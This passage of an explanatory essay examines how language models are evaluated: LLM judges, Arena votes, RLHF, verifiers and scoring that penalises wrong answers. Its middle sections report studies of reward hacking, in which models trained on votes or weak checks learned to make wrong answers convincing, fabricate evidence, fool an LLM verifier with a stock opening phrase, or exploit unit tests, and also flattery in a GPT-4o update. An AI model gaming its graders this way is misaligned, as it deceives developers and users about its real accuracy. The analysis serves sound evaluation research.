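A therefore lost 52 percentage points when the repeated text was moved from B to A, although no answer had become more or less correct. When exactly one reply was correct, the difference was only 7 points, which could have been chance. There were 108 such pairs, so a real effect of up to about 20 points is possible. The judge was also the strongest in the study, and one that couldn't tell which answer was right might well have chosen based on the repetition.

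Correcting the scores for length, headings, bold text, lists and a judge's preference for models from its own family changed the rankings only a little. This is reassuring for these judges and models, but it doesn't show that style is harmless in general. Disliking echo helps preference rankings match accuracy rankings because weak models echo and strong ones mostly don't. The leading chatbots on Arena rarely echo, so a voter choosing between two correct answers has to go by something else, such as layout or tone, which may be unrelated to the models' accuracy.

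### From LLM judges to people's votes

No people voted in the study, and the judges were asked only which reply was more likely to be correct. Arena's question is broader, so a voter can properly answer it by picking the friendlier reply. Asking people about correctness might help, but when Wu and Aji asked crowd workers about accuracy alone, the workers still rated a long answer with errors above a short correct one.

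The models were easier to tell apart than those at the top of a leaderboard, because Remeli and Hardt removed models until no two were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. This made little difference on GSM8K, which lost the most models. Restoring them raised the number of models from 27 to 41 and the distance from 7.4% to about 9%.

The wide range of ability probably matters more. On SimpleQA, the least accurate model was right on 4.4% of the questions it attempted and the most accurate on 53.8%. A method can put most pairs of models from such a range in the right order and still be unable to tell which of the top models is better. Kendall's distance doesn't show this, because it counts swapping first and second place the same as swapping the bottom two.

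No one had tuned a model to win these comparisons, and Remeli and Hardt say that their results don't test that case. A developer who knew that the judge disliked echo could remove it from a weak model, which would then win more of the non-discriminative pairs without answering more questions correctly.

### A study that found the opposite

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues concluded in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025) that LLM judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of knowledge, safety or instruction following. They studied Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated benchmark that uses a judge to imitate Arena's ranking. The judge compares each model's replies to 500 prompts with those of an older version of GPT-4.

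Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models' scores on Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena with their scores on LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with answer keys.

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.51 |
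| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.40 |

The preference rankings agreed better with each other than with the tests, but "do not correlate" is too strong. The correlations are all positive, and with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.51 runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be absent or very strong.

The experiment with altered replies is more convincing. Feuer and colleagues took replies from a model that scored well on Arena-Hard-Auto and changed one important fact in each, for example by changing a claim that something always holds to a claim that it never does. The model's score fell by 13%. Rewriting the original replies in a sarcastic tone, without changing the facts, lowered the score by 96%, and making them as short as possible lowered it by 63%. A penalty for sarcasm seven times as large as the one for a reversed fact is hard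 to defend, even though a long reply with one false claim may still be mostly useful. The penalty for short replies is easier to defend, because heavy compression can remove useful detail.

Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate style, correctness and other qualities separately. Across models, the style rating correlated almost perfectly with the overall score (0.999), while the correlation for correctness was lower but still high (0.88). Better models tend to do well on both, and nobody checked the correctness ratings against an answer key, so this doesn't establish that the judges ignored correctness.

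The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Remeli and Hardt | Feuer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for the judge | Questions with known answers | Varied requests without an answer key |
| What the judge looks for | The answer more likely to be correct | The better reply overall, including its accuracy, relevance and concision |
| What the preferences are checked against | Accuracy on the same questions | Scores on other tests |
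| Models | A wide range of sizes and abilities | Eight leading models, and many versions of one small model |

In most of their other comparisons, Feuer and colleagues used versions of Llama-3-8B that differed only in their later training. Six of these versions scored between 21.4% and 25.5% on knowledge tests, but their scores on Arena-Hard-Auto ranged from 4.3 to 40.8. A four-point gap in accuracy could hardly have produced so large a gap in preference, so style could affect the ranking much more than it could among Remeli and Hardt's models. Some of the versions had also been trained on preferences, which can raise a model's win rate without making it more accurate.

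Neither study varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A useful experiment would give Remeli and Hardt's questions and answers to the same judge twice, asking once for the correct answer and once for the better reply. If both rankings stayed close to the accuracy ranking, the known answers and the wide range of models would be the more likely explanation. Until someone runs this experiment, it is fairest to treat each result as holding in its own setting. Arena falls between the two settings, since many of its prompts have checkable answers but its voters give an overall preference.

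### Ordering models and judging a single answer

A judge's ranking of models can match their accuracy ranking even if the judge can't recognise correct answers. Testing that ability requires pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built 350 such pairs for *JudgeBench* from hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so the judge can't favour the answer from the better model, or the one in a cleaner house style, as it can when it ranks models.

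Tan and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and gave no credit if its choice changed. GPT-4o was right on 56.6% of the pairs, and o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, was right on 80.9%. A judge that guessed at random each time would pick the correct answer in both orders for only 25% of pairs, so Tan and colleagues are a little harsh in describing results near 50% as no better than random guessing.

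The models were about as accurate at judging answers as they were at solving the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and scored 56.6% as a judge, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and scored 64.3% as a judge. In mathematics, GPT-4o was right more often as a judge than as a solver (75% against 59%), but in coding it was right less often (60% against 74%). Seeing two candidate answers can make a calculation error easier to find, but it doesn't seem to help much with finding a bug.

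The instructions given to a judge can matter as much as the choice of judge. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, also tested judges on pairs of answers from a single model. When instructed to write its own answer first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct solution to 86% of the mathematics problems, compared with 63% under another common set of instructions. Even with the better instructions, it was right on only 54% of the programming pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

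Not all newer judges do better. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a judge based on text similarity scored 47.5% on JudgeBench, which is indistinguishable from chance. A stronger language model in the same study scored between 61.5% and 86.8%, depending on the benchmark.

Correctness is also among the qualities judges disagree about most. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 judges to compare replies on narrow qualities, such as specificity. When two judges had chosen different winners, they still agreed on 86% of these narrow comparisons on average, but they agreed only 66% of the time on which reply had the more correct final answer.

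A judge that is mediocre on single pairs can still produce a good ranking, because many of its mistakes cancel out. Suppose that only model A is right on 200 questions, only model B is right on 100, and the judge picks the correct answer 57% of the time whichever model wrote it. On these 300 questions, A can expect about 157 wins to B's 143 and has roughly a 79% chance of finishing ahead. With ten times as many questions, A's chance rises above 99%.

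Frick and colleagues' data on Arena votes contain a real example of this. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly predicted which of two replies a person had chosen only 66% of the time, excluding ties. Yet when the researchers used its choices to rank 20 models, the ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the one from people's votes. Gemini was predicting preference rather than correctness, but the same averaging applied.

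Judges' mistakes cancel out in a ranking only if they affect all the models equally. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this with AI agents that fix bugs in real software, where running the project's tests shows whether a fix works. The judges graded each fix without running it. Their rankings of 35 agents had correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with the rankings from the tests, but the judges were more likely to accept a failed fix from a more capable agent.

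That bias can make a ranking look better than the judging behind it, because it favours agents that deserve to rank highly anyway. Other biases favour weaker agents. In Li's data on customer-service agents, one judge preferred an agent whose success rate was nine points lower, because it penalised the better agent for a habit that had no effect on the outcome.

Hardt, Florian Dorner and Vivian Nastl proved in 2025 that a judge whose bias differs between models can reverse their ranking. Suppose, for example, that one agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks and another on 61%, and that the judge wrongly accepts 20% of each agent's failures. Suppose also that the judge recognises 80% of the weaker agent's successes but only 65% of the stronger agent's, because of some harmless habit of that agent's. It will then report success rates of 51.5% for the stronger agent and 56.6% for the weaker one.

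Adding more judges is only a partial remedy. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading judges from different companies provided about as much information as two independent ones, because they made many of the same mistakes. Adding five weaker open models, which made different mistakes, raised the total to the equivalent of nearly four independent judges.

Remeli and Hardt's results for gemma-3-27b-it show most clearly the difference between ordering models and checking answers. By grading SimpleQA answers directly, this judge put about 84% of the model pairs in the right order, but it also marked 91% of all attempted answers as correct. The three least accurate models were wrong on about nine in ten of the questions they attempted, yet the judge rejected at most 22% of any one model's answers. It rejected a smaller share of the best models' answers, so the order came out mostly right.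 Its grades would therefore be of some use for choosing between two of these models, but almost no use for finding out whether a particular answer was correct.

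## What happens when models are trained or selected to win votes

Remeli and Hardt ranked models that nobody had tuned to win their comparisons. Many developers do tune for votes, either by training a model on them or by releasing whichever version wins most often. A model can then win more votes with anything voters like, whether or not it makes the answers more correct.

### From votes to a trained model

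The usual way to train on votes is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect votes on pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model. This is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, r, predicting how much people will like the answer. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, normally under the same Bradley–Terry equation that Arena uses for its rankings, with r in place of a model's strength.

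A reward model scores individual answers, including ones that no person has seen, so it can replace the voters in the last step. In that step, the language model writes answers to thousands of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the language model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training directly raises only the score, so correctness improves only as far as the score tracks approval and approval tracks correctness.

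Training on votes can weaken the connection between the features voters reward and correctness. Voters on Search Arena, for example, valued an irrelevant citation almost as much as a supporting one. This does little harm while models add citations mainly when they have found something. But a model that learns from such votes could raise its score by adding citations to everything, and the number of citations would then be a much weaker sign of a correct answer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model's reward rises while its performance on the intended task gets worse.

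Based on the average figures from Jung and colleagues, a slight improvement in style can win a model as many votes as halving its errors. Changing the layout is usually easier than reducing errors, so training on votes may well change the layout first. When a model can't solve a problem at all, it can raise its score only by making its wrong answer more convincing.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

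Wen and colleagues tested this on models with about seven billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. They chose two tasks with answer keys. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, the model chooses between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argues for its choice. In the second, from the APPS dataset, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes every unit test for the problem (34 on average).

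They trained models with three different rewards:

- For the reading task, a general reward model learned from 38,716 Arena votes.
- In a separate run on the same task, a second reward model learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments about such passages.
- For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test rule matched people's verdicts better than the full set of tests did, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.49.

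People then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. For the reading task, 35 evaluators from the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Their pay ranged from $1 for a fully confident wrong verdict to $9 for a fully confident correct one.

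| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. Evaluators didn't try less hard after training. They used their full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

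On the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained version's evidence looked more relevant, and it argued more consistently for one answer. On the programming task, the trained model used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program relied on their own tests, which the trained model's programs often passed. One program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its clear structure made the error easy to find.

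The programming result is better evidence about weak tests than about votes, since that reward didn't use votes. In all three settings, people judged single answers instead of choosing between two, and a second answer for comparison might have helped them.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the other rewards. On the reading task, the reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so its arguments remained unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer who looked only at approval would have preferred the models trained on the other rewards, although their correctness had hardly improved.

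### What the reward model could see

In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it. The language model itself received only about the first 482 tokens of the passage. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified about 87% as insufficient.

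In these conditions the model could rarely do better than guess. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-based reward and found that, as in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained models also chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both the language model and the reward model the whole passage. This required switching to Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 couldn't process such long texts. They also changed the prompts to make the language model reason before answering and to tell the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't match the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

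Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They added that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they had never rewarded or prompted the model to deceive anyone.

The first part of the reply is somewhat convincing, because many voters on Search Arena don't seem to open the citations either. But the published paper doesn't mention the missing passages, and its own evaluators could see the passage. Shortening the text for the language model is harder to defend as an imitation of voting, because a voter's lack of time doesn't prevent a model from reading the question properly.

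The criticism also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original decline, although they say elsewhere that it does. They also count reward hacking only when accuracy falls, so a model that became more persuasive but no more accurate wouldn't count. In the programming setting, they found that training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the programming result.

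Wen's evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, and the criticism does not contradict this. It is uncertain how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. It seems most likely when neither the voters nor the reward model can check an answer, and much less likely when they can. Arena's mathematics voters pick the right answer about three-quarters of the time, so their votes give a reward model some information about correctness but also train it on their mistakes.

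*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of replies that received the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test about marketplace products, RLHF also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and statements that mislead without being false.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

A developer can also get more votes by choosing which version of a model to enter. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the head of its generative AI group announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena, as Willison records in *Llama 4*. That version differed from the one people could download.

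Arena responded that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of that version's battles, which contained long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It then tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

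Meta said that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental". Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder reported in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

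None of these accounts compares the accuracy of the two versions, so the standard version's lower rank doesn't prove that it made more mistakes. But anyone who chose Maverick for its score would have downloaded the standard version, which Arena's voters liked much less.

### Picking the best of many private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of two million Arena battles, found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, the model Meta then made public entered the leaderboard in second place. Google had ten private versions on Arena between January and March 2025. Much of the research team worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

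Private testing can inflate a score through luck alone. Every Arena score contains some random error, and the version with the highest score was probably luckier than the others. Versions can also differ in how much voters really like them. The table shows the average gain from publishing only the highest-scoring version in each case. The first column of gains assumes identical versions, each with a margin of error of ±13 points, which is about Arena's margin after 3,300 votes. The second assumes that true scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points and that Arena measures them exactly.

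| Versions tested | Gain from luck | Gain from real differences in popularity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 20 points |
| 50 | 15 points | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues' simulation gives larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the table's figure for luck, and expected that gain to fall to zero as new votes arrived.

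Singh and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, and a 17-point gap is not unusual with margins of around ±20. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. If the published margins are 95% intervals, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so the versions probably did differ in how well they could score.

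Arena says that helping developers find their best model is good, and that any substantial gain must come from a better model. "Better" here means more popular with voters, which is a reasonable standard for everyday chat. But if 27 versions are equally accurate and differ only in style, the winner keeps its 20-point gain however many new votes Arena collects, even though it answers no more questions correctly than the others.

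Access to Arena's data may similarly help models win votes. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to imitate Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. Arena objected that a fixed set of 500 prompts with no human votes can't show what would happen on Arena itself. The objection is fair, but the small gains elsewhere suggest that the model mainly learned what wins that kind of comparison.

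Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions of a model in private. If Arena tested a model before its release, it now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which corrects for lucky early scores. A developer that wants a score published before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. That rule would have caught the Maverick substitution, but it doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model tuned for votes.

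### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It says user feedback probably added to the problem because people sometimes favour agreeable replies.

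OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The ratings also aren't pairwise votes, and much of the bad advice concerned feelings and plans, where there is no correct answer to check against. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar preference for agreement on Arena, where the reply that agreed more with the user tended to win.

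User preference misled OpenAI again when the company decided whether to launch the new model. A small number of users tried it before the release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and based its decision on the users' response. If people enjoy flattery, asking them whether they like a model is a poor way to detect sycophancy.

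### Rewards from a verifier

For verifiable tasks, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks each answer and rewards the model only if the answer passes. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits it with the recent progress of models that reason before they answer.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes the advantage of a persuasive mistake wherever the verifier is right. If the area of a pan is 64 square inches, a confident and well-formatted answer of 81 gets no reward. It also doesn't depend on voters having the time or knowledge to check answers. But it doesn't reward clear explanations, and it can't help with tasks that have no verifiable answer, such as writing a birthday poem.

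It also creates a new target, because verifiers make mistakes too. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones. If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is

p + (1 − p)f

If a model is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 5% of its wrong answers, its average reward is 0.62. If the model learns to exploit the verifier during training, its accuracy could fall to 55% while its reward rises to 0.73, because the verifier now accepts 40% of its wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how this can happen with code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs those tests don't cover.

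*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which a language model served as the verifier. The model being trained stopped solving problems and produced only short openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the verifier kept accepting. Simple rules for matching answers are harder to fool in this way, but they can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, according to a summary of *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. For instance, a rule that checks for "1/2" may reject "0.5".

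Models can also exploit a verifier that works as intended. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) examines puzzles in which a model must find the rule behind a set of labelled examples, such as that trains with a red wagon go east. A model could instead list the eastbound trains one by one, and a verifier that checks only the labels would accept the list. GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which were trained with RLVR, used such shortcuts, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which were trained without it, did not.

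Those models differ in many other ways, but the paper also reports controlled training experiments. Training with the label-only verifier produced the shortcut. A stricter verifier also required the answer to work on a logically equivalent version of the puzzle. If the trains are renamed, for example, the red-wagon rule still works but the list does not. Training with this verifier eliminated the shortcut.

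Impossible tasks create the same incentive as the shortened passages in Wen's experiment, because no honest answer can earn the reward. Coding agents given such tasks often exploit the tests, according to research by Zhong and colleagues cited in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026).

A stronger grader can reduce reward hacking but may not eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models graded answers to medical and scientific prompts against lists of criteria, and a stronger panel of models checked the grades. When GPT-4o-mini did the grading, the reward climbed steeply while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger grader reduced this exploitation. Before training, it had agreed with the panel 92% of the time, compared with 76–82% for GPT-4o-mini. But throughout training, the panel still rejected some of the criteria that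 the stronger grader had newly marked as met.

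## Metrics that check the answer

The verifiers that reward a model during training can also test it afterwards. Voters' tastes don't affect the resulting accuracy score, but the verifier's mistakes do, and those mistakes depend on how the verifier works.

| Verifier | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String or symbolic matching | Final answer and reference answer | Tidies both, then compares them as text or as mathematics | Match or no match | Rejects a correct answer in an unusual format |
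| Language model with a reference answer | Question, answer and reference answer | Decides whether the two answers mean the same | Match or no match, sometimes "partly correct" or "not attempted" | Accepts a vague or incomplete answer |
| Unit tests | Program | Runs it on chosen inputs | Pass or fail | Misses a fault, or rejects a valid solution of another kind |
| Formal proof checker | Formal statement and proof | Checks every step against fixed rules | Accept or reject | Accepts a proof of something other than the intended problem |
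| Expert or language model marking a written proof | Proof, often with a model solution | Reads the argument step by step | Mark | Overlooks a gap |

### Matching short answers

The simplest verifier extracts the final answer from a reply and checks whether it matches the reference answer character for character. This check can reject "f(x)=2x" when the reference is "f(x) = 2 x", an example from *TinyV* (2025). Most matching programs therefore tidy both answers first, such as by removing spaces. Some then use algebra software to test whether the two expressions are equal, which is called symbolic matching.

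Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four matching programs without using a language model. Xin took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so every rejection was a mistake. The best program accepted 95.2% of the rewritten answers and the worst accepted 53.8%. Two settings of the same software library produced different results half the time. With the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

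Real answers contain fewer stray full stops than Xin's, so these figures are not error rates for a benchmark. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifiers, including some that used models' own answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based matching accepted were right, but it rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, it rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers.

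Matching rules occasionally accept wrong answers too. One of Xin's programs treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than about 0.01%, which is sensible for a measured voltage but not for a count. The program rejects 501 when the right answer is 500. But when the right answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

Wrongly rejected answers distort a ranking most when they come mainly from one model. Suppose model A answers 90% of the questions correctly and model B 80%, but the verifier rejects 12% of A's correct answers because they end with a full stop. A then scores 79.2% and ranks below B. Presentation can decide the order in a human vote too, but the verifier's error is much easier to fix, because anyone with the saved answers can run a better matching program on them.

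### Giving a language model the answer key

Rules work badly for checking answers in words, because people can phrase the same fact in many ways. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a language model to compare answers instead. The model under test answers the question in its own words. A second model receives the question, that answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. Unlike an LLM judge without a reference, the second model doesn't have to know the correct answer itself.

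Chandak and colleagues first tried this on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, where matching software could supply the correct verdicts. They measured agreement with those verdicts by Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

| Way of grading | Agreement (π) |
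|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the questions | 0.26 |

The model under test got about half the problems right, so chance agreement was about 50%. A π of 0.97 therefore means agreement on roughly 98.5% of answers, and 0.72 means agreement on about 86%. A very small model with the answer key did much better than a model nearly 400 times its size that didn't have the key.

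The verdicts treated as correct came from the library that Xin later tested. In that test, the library's default setting wrongly rejected a fifth of the rewritten answers. It can't have made many such mistakes here, because the language models' verdicts closely matched its own.

For science and general knowledge questions, people graded the answers by hand, using web search and calculators when needed. The better language models agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. When leading models graded without a reference answer, more than 80% of their mistakes were cases where they accepted a wrong answer.

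Multiple choice did badly because picking an option is easier than producing an answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose among the options without seeing the question. It was right 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where randomly guessing among ten options would give 10%.

Answer matching only works if a question has one right answer. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions, they had to discard more than half, and the rest leaned towards science and mathematics. They also didn't test whether a model could fool the grader, for example by listing several answers. That is a real risk, since *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that o3 gave credit for incomplete sets of solutions.

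Measured accuracy also depends on the grader. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. On the same problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones.

### When the answer key is wrong

Neither kind of grader can correct a mistake in the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems. In another study, researchers collected answers that a verifier had marked wrong and found that 16.4% were right, because the reference answer was incomplete or the matching had failed.

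If the answer key is wrong on 2% of the questions, a model that never makes a mistake scores 98%, while one that has memorised the key scores 100%. These errors hardly matter when models score around 60%, but they can determine the ranking when all the models score above 95%.

To find errors in an answer key, experts should recheck both the questions that strong models get "wrong" and a random sample of the answers that match the key. If they recheck only the disagreements, every correction raises a model's score, and nobody finds the cases where the model and the key make the same mistake. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers, avoided rechecking only the disagreements for this reason.

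### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

Plain accuracy gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

A penalty changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

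p − k(1 − p)

from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 4, the value that *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses, it should answer when it is more than 80% sure.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends stating the required confidence t in the question and setting the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). Without a stated threshold, a model may lose points only because it was more cautious than the examiner wanted. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

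Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, applied a penalty of 1 to 6,000 short factual questions from 42 fields, including law, health and software. They told the models to answer only if confident, but not what a wrong answer would cost. A language model with the reference answer sorts each reply into one of four groups. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, for which the reference is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The net score is

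100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, revised it in October 2026. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46. Readers can roughly calculate from the published scores how each model reached its result.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
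|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partly right or not attempted | 10% | 37% |
| Net score, wrong answers cost 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Net score, wrong answers cost 4 | −20 | 40 |
| F-score | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The F-score in the last row combines the share of all questions that a model got right with the share of attempted questions that it got right. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) defines it as 2c / (2c + 2i + a), where c, i and a are the numbers of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. Here, partly right answers count as abstentions.

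Claude is ahead on accuracy, Gemini is ahead on net score, and the F-score doesn't distinguish them. Gemini leads whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. A penalty that large probably suits a pharmacist checking a dose, but possibly not someone collecting ideas for a quiz. Pairwise voters also penalize wrong answers to some degree, but they don't state how much, and they often don't know which answer was wrong.

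These results show that the choice of metric can change the ranking, but the ranking is already slightly out of date. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led on accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra was second.

Many models still guess rather than abstain. In tests for *Jais 3* (2026) on another set of factual questions, two of three leading models guessed on almost every question they could not answer correctly. The paper presents a family of models that usually abstain, so their developers had reason to choose a test that shows this. But a model can also look reliable by answering very few questions. Jackson and colleagues noted that a model refusing every question would have come fourth out of 36 on their original net score, even though its accuracy and F-score would both have been zero.

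### Leaked questions

Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. If the published questions had leaked into training data and models had memorised them, models would score higher on those than on the private ones. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so leaks of those questions don't seem to have raised scores on this test.

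Keeping questions private prevents outsiders from checking the answer key for mistakes. Publishing a sample is a reasonable compromise if the sample resembles the rest.

### Running programs

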